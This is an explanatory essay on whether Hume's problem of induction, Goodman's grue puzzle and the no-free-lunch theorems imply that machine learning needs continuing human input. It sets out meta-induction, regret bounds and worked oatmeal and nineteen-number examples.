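# Do the Problem of Induction and the No-Free-Lunch Theorems Limit Autonomous Learning?

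## What is the argument that learning systems need people?

The problem of induction, which David Hume put in its classic form in the eighteenth century, is the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about things we have not observed from things we have. Its closest counterpart in computer science is the set of no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, they show that no learning method beats any other on average over every possible problem. Some people have argued from these two results that machines can learn only so far unless people keep supplying the assumptions on which learning depends.

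### Three data points and a guess

A learner here is any rule that takes data and returns predictions or actions, whether a program, an animal or a person carries it out. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a learner a small prediction problem. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where it maps 0.

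Most people answer 0, because they guess that the rule is $f_1(x) = x$. But consider

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with the arithmetic wrapping round after 18, as on a clock with nineteen hours. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ fits the data exactly as well as $f_1$ does, and it sends 0 to 9. Nor is $f_2$ a lone troublemaker. About 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, and they split evenly over the nineteen possible answers, some 15 quintillion for each.

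The target function is the true rule. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. The bias often lies in the hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules from which the learner chooses. Here, a learner that considers only straight lines settles on $f_1$, while one that considers only rules of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$ settles on $f_2$, although each has 361 candidates.

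Ebtekar and colleagues rigged that second class by building it from the leading terms of $f_2$. They argue that the data cannot reveal this, because the two classes have the same size and fit the same observations. Each class does well if the target is the function it favours and badly if the target is the one the other class favours. The reader's feeling that straight lines are the natural choice is itself an inductive bias.

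### What people put in

In today's AI systems, people make most of these choices. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, picture standard machine learning as an assembly line of engineers and data scientists, and conclude that current systems have "outsourced" their learning to human experts. Their complaint covers several quite different services, which are worth separating:

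- Design. People choose the architecture and the learning algorithm, and work out the sequence of training stages.
- Data. People collect, format and filter what the system trains on.
- Objective. People write the loss or reward function, the number that training pushes down or up.
- Checking of results. People judge whether the output is right, and keep the versions that pass.
- Correction while the system runs. People notice that a system in use is failing under new conditions, and they adjust it or build another.

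Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, so when the world drifts away from the training data, experts have to correct the model by rebuilding it with new data. They contrast this with a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or stop and daydream about it, switching between these without help.

A learning system can do without one kind of human input while relying heavily on another. Self-supervised learning needs no human labels because it takes its prediction targets from the data itself, such as the next word of a text. But as Dupoux and colleagues point out, somebody usually still has to supply suitable data and devise the procedure that turns it into inputs and targets. A program that learns by acting gathers its own data but depends on a well-specified reward. The term "autonomous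 learning" is therefore most useful when defined as learning that continues without new human input of a stated kind. The definition includes "new" because relying on a design that someone wrote once is different from relying on an engineer who can still intervene.

Dupoux and colleagues treat all this as an engineering problem. They propose a controller that would switch between learning from observation and learning from action, and would take over the data filtering that people now do by hand. They suggest setting the system's starting state through an optimisation process modelled on evolution. The claim that people are indispensable in principle needs a further argument.

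### The argument in five steps

Put together from its parts, that argument runs as follows.

1. Data alone do not fix a generalisation, so every learner needs an inductive bias.
2. No bias suits every situation, and a learner cannot learn a bias without an earlier bias to learn it with.
3. A suitable bias must therefore come from outside the learner.
4. The outside source is people, who must keep supplying it as new problems arise.
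5. So learning without human input is limited.

Step 1 is the lesson of the nineteen numbers. The first claim in step 2 repeats the point about $f_1$ and $f_2$, that a bias that helps with one target hurts with the other. The second claim responds to the objection that a learner could look back over its past problems and see which bias worked. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a single data point in a larger learning problem, which is to predict what the next problem will be like. The same counting applies to this larger problem. Any number of solved problems is compatible with every possible next one, so the learner needs a bias about problems before it can learn a bias from them.

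If neither the present data nor past experience can supply the bias, it must come from somewhere else (step 3). In step 4, that source is people. This step is appealing mostly because teams of people usually choose the architecture and training data of current systems. Under step 4, people must also remain available to supply new assumptions if those that suit today's problems need not suit tomorrow's.

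Ebtekar and colleagues come about as close to steps 1 to 3 as anyone in the research literature. They hold that any method that makes meaningful predictions begins with a bias "external to the data", but this phrase does not specify whether the bias is also external to the learner. They also remark that textbook statistics gives no guidance on which assumptions to choose, and so in effect leaves the choice to human design. But they do not take step 4. They count evolution as a source of bias alongside engineers, and they model the engineer as another information-processing system, who can pass on what she knows but cannot create useful information from nothing.

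Step 4 matters to physicists because they rely on the output of learning systems when they claim discoveries. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) list inductive bias among the limits that neither scale nor optimisation can remove, and they give physicists a continuing role in designing experiments and evaluating results. They worry that a program may separate interesting particle collisions from background very well by exploiting a quirk of the detector, and that physicists who trust it could then announce a false discovery. This supports human checking where the standard of proof is high, but Grosso and colleagues do not infer from it that a learner without physicists would stop improving.

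### Three things "limited" can mean

The conclusion in step 5 is ambiguous, and much of the quarrelling about it comes from people who have different conclusions in mind.

The argument may express a limit on justification, meaning that nobody can show that a learner is reliable without making assumptions. The guess that 0 goes to 0 may be correct, but the three observations do not show that it is. The argument may instead express a limit on breadth, meaning that no learner does well in every possible situation. A learner that favours straight lines will do badly if $f_2$ is the true function.

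Or it may express a limit on reach, the claim that a learner without continuing human input must stop improving at some point. The example would need to include time and a person to illustrate this claim. The learner would get a certain number of the nineteen values right, then improve no further until someone told it which class of rules to search.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A program that can only play chess has very little breadth, but it could still improve every year without human help, and its narrowness would not limit how good it becomes at chess. A learner can also succeed year after year even though nobody could have proved beforehand that it would. Of the three, only the limit on reach is about people.

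### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The best-known use of the no-free-lunch theorems against an AI forecast is a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. It argued against the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would do the same in turn, until AI far surpassed human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the essay at length and replied to it that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

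Chollet uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue for a limit on breadth. He argues that no algorithm outperforms chance across all possible problems, so "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and one can understand an intelligence only relative to a specific problem. He also suggests something like a limit on reach when he asks whether future superhuman AIs could build successors that surpass them and answers, "No, no more than any of us can."

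Chollet supports that answer mostly with observations rather than the theorem. He points out that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. Science has advanced at a steady pace while the effort going into it has grown, and any self-improving system runs into bottlenecks elsewhere. He uses the theorem only at the start, to suggest that intelligence is specific to an environment, and infers from this that tuning the brain alone cannot raise intelligence without end. The limit he describes also applies to any single mind, human or artificial. Such a mind lacks a civilisation, and Chollet expects future AIs to be contributing members of one.

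Yudkowsky grants the theorem and denies that it matters in the universe we have. His illustration uses coin tosses. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. A second follows Laplace's rule of succession: after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

No method can beat the fixed predictor on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule predicts almost as well within a couple of hundred tosses, and it does just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can learn a wider range of patterns than Laplace's rule can. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, a person notices the sequence, while Laplace's rule only converges on a one-third probability of heads. Solomonoff induction is broader still, though nobody can run it. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs, giving shorter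 programs more weight.

If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, none of these predictors would beat a coin-flip guess on average, and a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. The real world has more regularity than that, so it makes sense to call some learners more general than others in it. Yudkowsky observes that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, because enough of what is true on Earth is also true there.

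Yudkowsky's other objection is that the argument infers too much. A learner needs some experience to get from a broad prior, its initial weighting of the candidate rules, to skill at a particular problem, but that does not show that it needs a lot or that the need slows it down much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a system could not do the same for reasoning in general, and says that the matter "isn't settled by any theorem of computer science known to me". He therefore accepts that no learner can do well in every conceivable world, but rejects the claim that this limits how capable it can become. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem, and thought that citing it to settle the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

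Chollet later used the theorem with more qualifications. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he notes that it assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which the tasks that matter in our universe do not follow. He takes its central message to be that "to learn from data, one must make assumptions about it". He still holds that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people can find a near-optimal short route through a few points on a map almost at a glance, but do badly when asked for the longest route. But he sees no reason to treat human ability as an upper bound, and allows that people may build systems that generalise better than they do. He recommends that designers hard-code the assumptions infants seem to start with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Designers can provide this human input once, when they design the system.

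### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

The dispute over breadth resumed in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "We suck." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

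Hassabis did not dispute the theorem, and agreed that any finite system has to specialise in practice, to some degree, in the kind of problem it is learning. He claimed that a general architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, brains and large AI models both approximate such an architecture, and he gave more weight to the fact that humans invented chess than to their imperfect play. He did not say that the data must come from people.

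Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out his side of the case in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cover every computable task. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has none left for any one of them. In reply to Hassabis, and to Elon Musk, who had sided with him, they argue that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so even a brain that is a universal computer in theory can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

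The points above concern breadth. On reach, Goldfeder and colleagues lean against the view that machines need people, so citing their paper in support of that view misreads it. They hold that systems with well-defined objectives can surpass human performance without imitating people, through self-play, evolutionary search or exploration in simulation. They propose that the field aim for a system that adapts quickly enough to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans cannot do.

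### Other uses of the theorems

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) likewise argues for a limit on breadth, claiming that calling a system general means nothing until one specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, and the system's resources. Majumdar also makes a separate argument about justification, based on undecidability results, which concern what no program can determine about programs. Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure, including the system's own, can fully certify a system as generally intelligent. This comes close to a limit on reach, because Majumdar calls self-improvement schemes "ill-posed" if they rely on the system certifying its own generality, though the objection doesn't apply to schemes without that requirement.

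Looser versions of the argument have circulated for years. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, report that people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that research should stick to specific domains. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describes a bolder argument that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible, so worries about AGI are overblown. That conclusion would also require some limit on how capable a less than fully general system can become.

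An outright claim of impossibility can also rest on different grounds. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. On that view, no amount of human help would remove the obstacle.

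## What did Hume and Goodman show about induction?

The first step of the argument, that data alone do not determine a generalisation, comes from philosophy. Hume, who published his case in 1739 and a shorter version in 1748, asked what could justify any prediction at all. In the twentieth century, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added the problem of which prediction to make. People often treat these two separate problems as one.

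### Hume's argument

Bread has nourished people so far, so the next loaf will nourish them too. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of the 1748 version, asks what supports that step. People can see a loaf's colour and feel its texture, but they cannot see whatever makes it nourishing, and experience informs them only about loaves they have already eaten. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an encyclopedia entry, reconstructs the argument in eight premises:

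1. There are only two kinds of argument: demonstrative ones, which use reason alone, and probable ones, which draw on experience.
2. The inference to the next loaf presupposes that nature is uniform, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. Anyone can deny without contradiction that nature is uniform. So no demonstrative argument establishes uniformity.
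5. Any probable argument for uniformity presupposes uniformity.
6. An argument may not presuppose its own conclusion. So no probable argument establishes uniformity either.
7. Without an argument for uniformity, no chain of reasoning leads from past loaves to the next one.
8. Without such a chain, the inference lacks justification.

In support of premise 4, Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Nobody expects this, but it involves no contradiction, so logic cannot rule it out. Premise 5 concerns the most natural defence of induction, that it has worked so far. That defence infers future success from past success, so it can persuade only someone who already trusts induction.

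A weaker goal is to prove by reason alone that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Such proofs usually need a prior, and the prior determines the answer. Suppose a coin has landed heads ten times. If every long-run frequency of heads was equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule gives the next toss an 11/12 probability of heads. If every sequence of tosses was equally likely, the probability is still 1/2. Both priors treat all possibilities as equally likely and differ only in whether the possibilities are frequencies or sequences. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, sees no objective way to choose between them. The probability calculus at least makes Hume's point easier to locate, because the assumption that nature is uniform is in the prior.

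Philosophers disagree about premise 8. According to Henderson, some scholars think Hume stopped at premise 7, describing how minds work without judging what people are entitled to believe. Hume's text gives them some support. He observes that infants and even animals improve by experience, though they have no justification to offer. A child who has touched a candle flame keeps away from candles, and nobody thinks the child has a subtle argument for the uniformity of nature. Hume attributes the inference to custom, or habit, and says of his own position, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point".

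### Goodman's "grue"

Even if we grant Hume's missing premise that nature is uniform, we still can't derive a prediction from it, because nature is uniform in some respects and not in others. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one.

Goodman made the difficulty precise with an invented word. An object is *grue* if people observe it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if they do not observe it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald dug up after $t$. Assuming that the future will resemble the past does not help, because new emeralds would resemble the old ones under either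 hypothesis, by being green under the first or grue under the second.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which language one starts from, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is rigged. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define *green* with a date, as grue for things observed before $t$ and bleen for everything else.

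The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ from the nineteen-number problem pose Goodman's puzzle in arithmetic, and a preference for straight lines is like a preference for "green". Goodman's result, rather than Hume's, therefore supports the claim that every learner needs an inductive bias. Hume showed a limit on justification, which is that nobody can justify a bias from the ground up.

### Can a method work if nobody can justify it?

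The obvious reply is that an unjustified method may succeed, but we have no reason to expect it to. The philosopher Roger White stated the principle behind this reply, and Schurz accepts it. If a person asks whether the method behind a belief is reliable and has no justification for thinking it is, they have no justification for the belief either.

White's principle is plausible, but it is about what a person may believe. Suppose two identical programs predict the same river levels, and one program's owner has read Hume and worries about induction, while the other's has never thought about it. The principle may permit the owners to believe different things, but the programs will predict equally well.

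One response to Hume's problem is externalism, the view that a belief is justified if the method behind it is reliable, whether or not anyone can show this. Schurz rejects this view because it could in principle also justify beliefs formed by a counter-inductive method or by clairvoyance guided by God. Another response is to use induction to justify induction, on the ground that a fundamental rule has nothing more basic to rest on. But as Henderson explains, bad rules can be defended in the same way. A counter-inductivist expects the opposite of what has mostly happened, so from the fact that counter-induction has mostly failed, he concludes that it will now succeed.

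In practice the owner will look at the program's record. A sceptic can reject that evidence as circular, but must then also reject the record of any engineer hired to supervise the program. The engineer's assumptions come from experience, or from evolution, which is itself a kind of experience, and they have no non-circular proof either. Adding a person therefore doesn't help if the objection to a program learning alone is that its assumptions lack proof.

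### Norton: local facts instead of rules

Hume's circle arises when a general rule of induction has to be justified by that same rule. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton denies that induction has any universal rules and holds that background facts about a subject determine which inferences about it are good.

Norton's main example is Marie Curie, who examined one sample of radium chloride and inferred that all samples would be alike in their crystal structure. "One A is B, so all As are B" is hopeless as a general rule, but Curie's inference was good because nineteenth-century researchers had discovered how crystalline substances behave. Similarly, a pollster can infer from a sample to a population if each individual had an equal chance of selection, which is a fact about how the pollster drew the sample. Each inference relies on a specific fact, so neither needs the assumption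 that nature as a whole is uniform. In a précis of his second book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2025) concludes that one cannot even state Hume's problem within his theory, because it is a problem about justifying rules.

The facts about crystals came from earlier inductions, though, and those needed facts of their own. This looks like Hume's circle again, or an endless regress. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, replies to several versions of the worry:

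- *Each supporting fact must be more general than the last, without end.* Norton answers that mature sciences have no such hierarchy. Historical records help to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and radiocarbon dating in turn supports the dates that historians work out.
- *The first inference can never get started.* He compares a young science to an arch, which builders hold up with scaffolding until the last stone is in. Investigators can adopt a hypothesis provisionally, as long as they later find independent support for it. Ptolemy's followers inferred the distances of the planets from the hypothesis that the heavenly spheres were packed as closely as possible, and support for it never came. Copernicus's sun-centred hypothesis also gave distances, and Newton's mechanics later supported it.
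- *The support must eventually run in circles.* Norton agrees that it does, and denies that this is always harmful. A circle does damage if it leads to a contradiction or leaves a question open, and scientists deal with both in the ordinary way, by revising a claim or collecting more evidence.

This describes how scientists reason much better than Hume's bread example or a principle of uniformity does, but it is less convincing as an answer to a sceptic. Henderson reports doubts about whether the theory avoids general rules, and also the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that replacing a circle with a regress leaves Hume's conclusion much as it was. Goodman's puzzle also seems to return on a larger scale. We could write a second version of all present-day chemistry that agrees with the first about everything before $t$ and differs afterwards. Its claims would support one another just as tightly.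 Norton expects competition between two such systems to be unstable, because new evidence will strengthen one and weaken the other. But evidence that arrives before $t$ cannot do that here, because both versions agree about it.

If Norton is right, a learner's inductive bias on a new problem can consist largely of what it has already found out, plus some provisional guesses that it checks later. His theory doesn't require a person to hold the facts or make the guesses, but it suggests that a learner with little background knowledge will generalise badly, however good its algorithm is.

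### Schurz: the best of the available methods

An older strategy is to accept that Hume was right and look for a weaker kind of justification. Hans Reichenbach compared induction to an operation on a very sick patient. The surgeon does not know that it will work, only that if anything can save the patient, this can. Reichenbach's rule was to project the frequency observed so far. If the frequency ever settles down, the rule will arrive at it. But as Henderson notes, so will endlessly many other rules, and all of them may take longer than anyone has. Reichenbach also considered the objection that a soothsayer might do better than induction. He answered that we could learn this by induction, by checking the soothsayer's record.

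Schurz built his theory of meta-induction on that thought. Meta-induction is induction about methods instead of events. Schurz tries to prove that the resulting method is optimal, meaning that in the long run no method available to the learner does better. He no longer tries to prove that it is reliable.

The learner works in rounds. Every available method predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1, and then the event turns out to be 0 or 1. A method's loss in that round is the distance between its number and the event. The learner predicts a weighted average of the methods' numbers, and gives more weight to methods that have done well. In Schurz's version the weight depends on how far a method's success rate exceeds the learner's own. A close relative gives method $i$ the weight

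$$w_i = e^{-\eta L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is the method's total loss so far and $\eta$ sets how quickly a bad record costs a method its influence. Computer scientists had worked out the mathematics already, and Henderson traces the results to a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi.

The averaging is essential. Suppose a learner copies whichever of two methods is ahead, and in every round the leader is wrong and the other method is right, so the lead switches back and forth between them. After 1,000 rounds, each method has been wrong 500 times and the copier 1,000 times. A learner that averages would have predicted about one half throughout and had a total loss of about 500.

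Regret here is the learner's total loss $L$ minus the total loss $L^*$ of the best single method in hindsight. To see why it stays small, follow the sum of all the weights. With $N$ methods it starts at $N$. After $T$ rounds it is still at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, because the best method's weight alone is that large. But the learner can lose heavily only in rounds when methods with a lot of weight lose heavily, and those rounds shrink the sum. More exactly, a round in which the learner loses $\ell$ leaves the sum at no more than $e^{-\eta \ell + \eta^2/8}$ times its previous value. Putting the two facts together gives

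$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the bound becomes

$$L - L^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, total regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, the bound on the total rises to about 339, but the bound on the average falls to about 0.003. Increasing the number of methods from 10 to 1,000 raises the bound on total regret for 1,000 rounds only from about 34 to about 59.

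The derivation assumes nothing about nature, so its result holds whether events are random, follow a law, or are chosen by a demon to make the learner predict wrongly. For example, on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, two methods that Schurz describes get opposite results. One predicts whichever event has been more common so far, with ties going to 1, and is wrong every time. The other predicts the opposite and is right every time. A learner that uses the weights above to combine these two methods shifts its weight to the second within a few dozen rounds and loses about 10 points over 1,000 rounds. It makes counter-inductive predictions about events because it reasons inductively from the methods' past success.

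Schurz then uses meta-induction to justify ordinary induction. Inductive methods have so far been more successful than their rivals, so meta-induction favours them. He argues that this appeal to past success is no longer circular, because the justification of meta-induction did not rely on it.

### Wolpert's objection

David Wolpert does not think meta-induction solves Hume's problem. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he points out that his theorems apply to meta-induction too. Averaged over all possible sequences of binary events, a meta-inductive learner is wrong half the time, as is a learner that guesses.

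He accepts the regret bound and calls it a "free lunch". In his view, it comes from comparing methods head to head on each sequence, whereas the theorems compare average performance, calculated separately for each method. Someone who follows standard Bayesian decision theory chooses the method with the lowest expected loss, so head-to-head comparisons give them no reason to prefer one method over another.

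Wolpert also describes a learner that tests several methods on its data and uses the one with the *worst* score. He shows that under some priors this learner beats random guessing, while one that uses the best-scoring method does worse than random guessing. So the claim that choosing by past success will work if anything will is, in one clear sense, false. He adds that scientists consider few theories at a time and seldom switch, so the bounds offer little support for what they do.

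Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that the averages are not neutral. To average over all sequences with equal weight is in effect to adopt the prior on which they are all equally likely, and on that prior the past never carries any information about the future. Wolpert had said that the result survives if one averages over all priors instead. Schurz replies that this brings the same prior back one level up. If $p$ is the probability of a 1 and every value of $p$ is equally likely, the expected probability is

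$$\int_0^1 p \, dp = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Schurz says that in the long run this prior gives zero probability to all the worlds in which meta-induction pulls ahead of inferior methods, although there are uncountably many of them and they are the only worlds in which intelligent prediction has a chance of success. The optimality result covers only methods the meta-inductive learner has access to. Once the perverse learner is one of them, the meta-inductive learner's success rate will approach the perverse learner's wherever the perverse learner does best. Schurz concedes that meta-induction has a small short-run regret, but thinks it worth accepting.

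Wolpert and Schurz agree about the mathematics. In a world of pure noise, ten methods lose about 500 points each over 1,000 rounds, and so does the learner that combines them. The bound holds, but nobody has gained anything. Wolpert is right that the bound gives no reason to expect a low loss, though as Schurz correctly points out, it was never meant to guarantee one. It seems an incomplete answer to Hume, because a person who asks whether the next loaf will nourish learns only that, over a long series of loaves, they will do little worse than their best adviser.

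This modest guarantee is still valuable for a machine that has to learn by itself. If the machine observes the right answer after each prediction, it can choose among methods without a human to check the results and without knowing what kind of world it is in. Somebody or something must still supply the loss function.

The learner also needs good methods to select from, and the bound does not provide them. If every method in the pool is useless, the learner will perform about as badly as the best of them. The bound also gives limited protection when the best method changes over time. Suppose one method is always right for 1,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 1,000, and a second method does the reverse. The learner will follow the first method until nearly the end. Its regret will be tiny because each method was wrong in 1,000 rounds, but the learner will have been wrong for most of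 the second half. A learner that gives old results less weight would switch sooner, but the rate at which it discounts them has to be set somehow.

### Which problem do the no-free-lunch theorems formalise?

Computer scientists often present the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of Hume's argument. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, quotes several who do, including Wolpert, and argues that the theorems correspond to Goodman's argument instead.

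His evidence is that the proof pairs targets the way Goodman pairs "green" with "grue", and doesn't use Hume's argument that justifying induction is circular. For every target function that sorts cases into two classes, there is another that has the same values on the training data and the opposite values everywhere else. A learner sees the same data for both and makes the same predictions, so every unseen case it gets right on one target, it gets wrong on the other. Its average accuracy on new cases is therefore one half.

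Lauc admits that Goodman's riddle does not perfectly match the no-free-lunch theorems. Goodman constructed a single example to show that some words are fit for generalising and others are not, while the theorems cover all learners and all targets. Lauc closes part of this gap by restating the riddle as a claim about averages. In his version, any inductive strategy does no better than chance when its performance is averaged over all possible languages for describing the data.

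He is right about the construction, and it affects what one can infer. Hume's argument is usually read as leaving a learner with no justified prediction. In Goodman's puzzle, by contrast, the learner has too many candidate predictions and could make a good one if it had a suitable preference among them. Hume's problem returns only when someone has to justify giving the "green" targets more weight than the "grue" ones, whereas the averages in the no-free-lunch theorems weight them equally.

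## What exactly do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

There are two kinds of no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners have the same expected error on unseen cases if every target function is weighted equally. Existence no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner fails in some situation where another learner succeeds. The averaged kind is better known and has the stranger conclusion, but it depends on the equal weighting. People who reject that weighting still have to accept the existence theorems, because their conclusion doesn't involve any weighting.

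### Eight breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, prove the simplest averaged theorem using an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the previous days. Eight histories are possible. A learner needs one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each way the first day can go), and four for the third (one for each way the first two days can go). These seven guesses can each be either T or N, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible learners.

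Two of them, the repeater and the contrarian, predict T on the first morning. After that, the repeater predicts that each day will be like the day before, while the contrarian predicts that each day will be the opposite of the day before.

| History | Repeater's mistakes | Contrarian's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
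| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

The two learners do well in different histories, but both columns contain one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. If a learner's error is the share of its guesses that are wrong, each of them has an average error of

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot \frac{1}{3} + 3 \cdot \frac{2}{3} + 1 \cdot 1\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The other 126 learners have the same counts. For any learner, exactly one history produces a given pattern of hits and misses, such as right, wrong, right, because each morning one outcome makes the learner's guess right and the other makes it wrong. The eight histories therefore match the eight patterns one to one. Over $T$ days, every learner makes exactly $k$ mistakes in $\binom{T}{k}$ of the $2^T$ histories.

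This is stronger than a statement about averages, because all learners have the same spread of good and bad results. A learner that gives probabilities, however, can narrow its spread by hedging. If it predicts 50% every morning, and its error is the distance between its prediction and the outcome, its error is one half in every history. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that hedging does not change the average.

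### Why only unseen cases count

Most machine learning involves sorting cases into classes. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's second example, a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. The learner has tasted six kinds and must give each of the other two one of two labels, so four labellings are possible. Whatever the learner answers, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four labellings, its error on the two untasted kinds is again one half.

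Ebtekar and colleagues give the general count. Suppose a function has $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and a learner has observed its value at $m$ inputs. Each of the $n-m$ remaining inputs can still have any of the $k$ values, so

$$k^{\,n-m}$$

functions fit the data. Fixing the value at one unseen input leaves $n-m-1$ inputs free, so $k^{\,n-m-1}$ of those functions give that input any particular value. In the nineteen-number problem, the two counts are $19^{16}$ and $19^{15}$. A learner that begins by giving every function equal weight therefore learns nothing from the three observations, and still gives each answer a probability of 1/19.

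Testing doesn't help such a learner either. Suppose it holds back two further observations as a test. It draws functions at random from those that fit the first three observations until it finds one that also passes the test, which takes 361 draws on average. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this function is still random everywhere else, so its prediction for 0 is right only one time in nineteen.

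The theorems concern only mistakes on cases outside the training data, which Wolpert calls off-training-set error. If all eight kinds of bowl counted equally, a learner that remembered the six it had tasted would have an average error of 1/8, while one that ignored its data would have an average error of 1/2. Memory alone would account for the difference, so Wolpert excludes the seen cases to measure only generalisation.

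Most of learning theory, however, measures error over all cases, including ones the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no clear reason to prefer Wolpert's measure when labels are noisy. If bowls of one kind are tasty only 70% of the time, a learner that has tasted one still has more to learn about that kind.

### Wolpert's and Schaffer's theorems

The full averaged theorem dates from the mid-1990s. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, stated a version that drew on Wolpert's earlier work: good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal degree of bad performance in others. The other standard source is Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. In the two-class case, the theorem is that for every learner $A$ and every training set that leaves some cases unseen,

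$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{error of } A \text{ on unseen cases}\right] = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The expectation is an average over training sets and over all ways of labelling the cases, weighting every labelling equally. This includes noisy labellings, under which a case has some probability of belonging to each class. The equal weighting applies only to the labellings. The cases can occur with any frequencies, so it makes no difference if hot bowls are much more common than cold ones.

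The theorem also depends on how mistakes are scored. It holds for zero-one loss, which counts every wrong label equally. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert reports that some learners do better than others on average under other measures, such as quadratic loss, the square of the distance between prediction and outcome. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal weight. A learner that predicts 0 or 1 has an expected quadratic loss of 1/2, while one that always predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of 1/4. This advantage means rather little, because it comes from never choosing between the two outcomes.

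The results look odd when applied to ordinary good practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two professors who design search programs. Professor Smith's programs have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far. Averaged over all possible universes, a bet that Smith will keep winning does no better than a bet that Jones will start to win, even if Jones's programs only search at random. By the same reasoning, Wolpert's perverse learner, which picks the method with the worst score, does as well on average as a learner that picks the method with the best score. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to produce an actual target on which the perverse learner wins, but the theorem guarantees that such targets exist and that together they offset the targets on which it loses.

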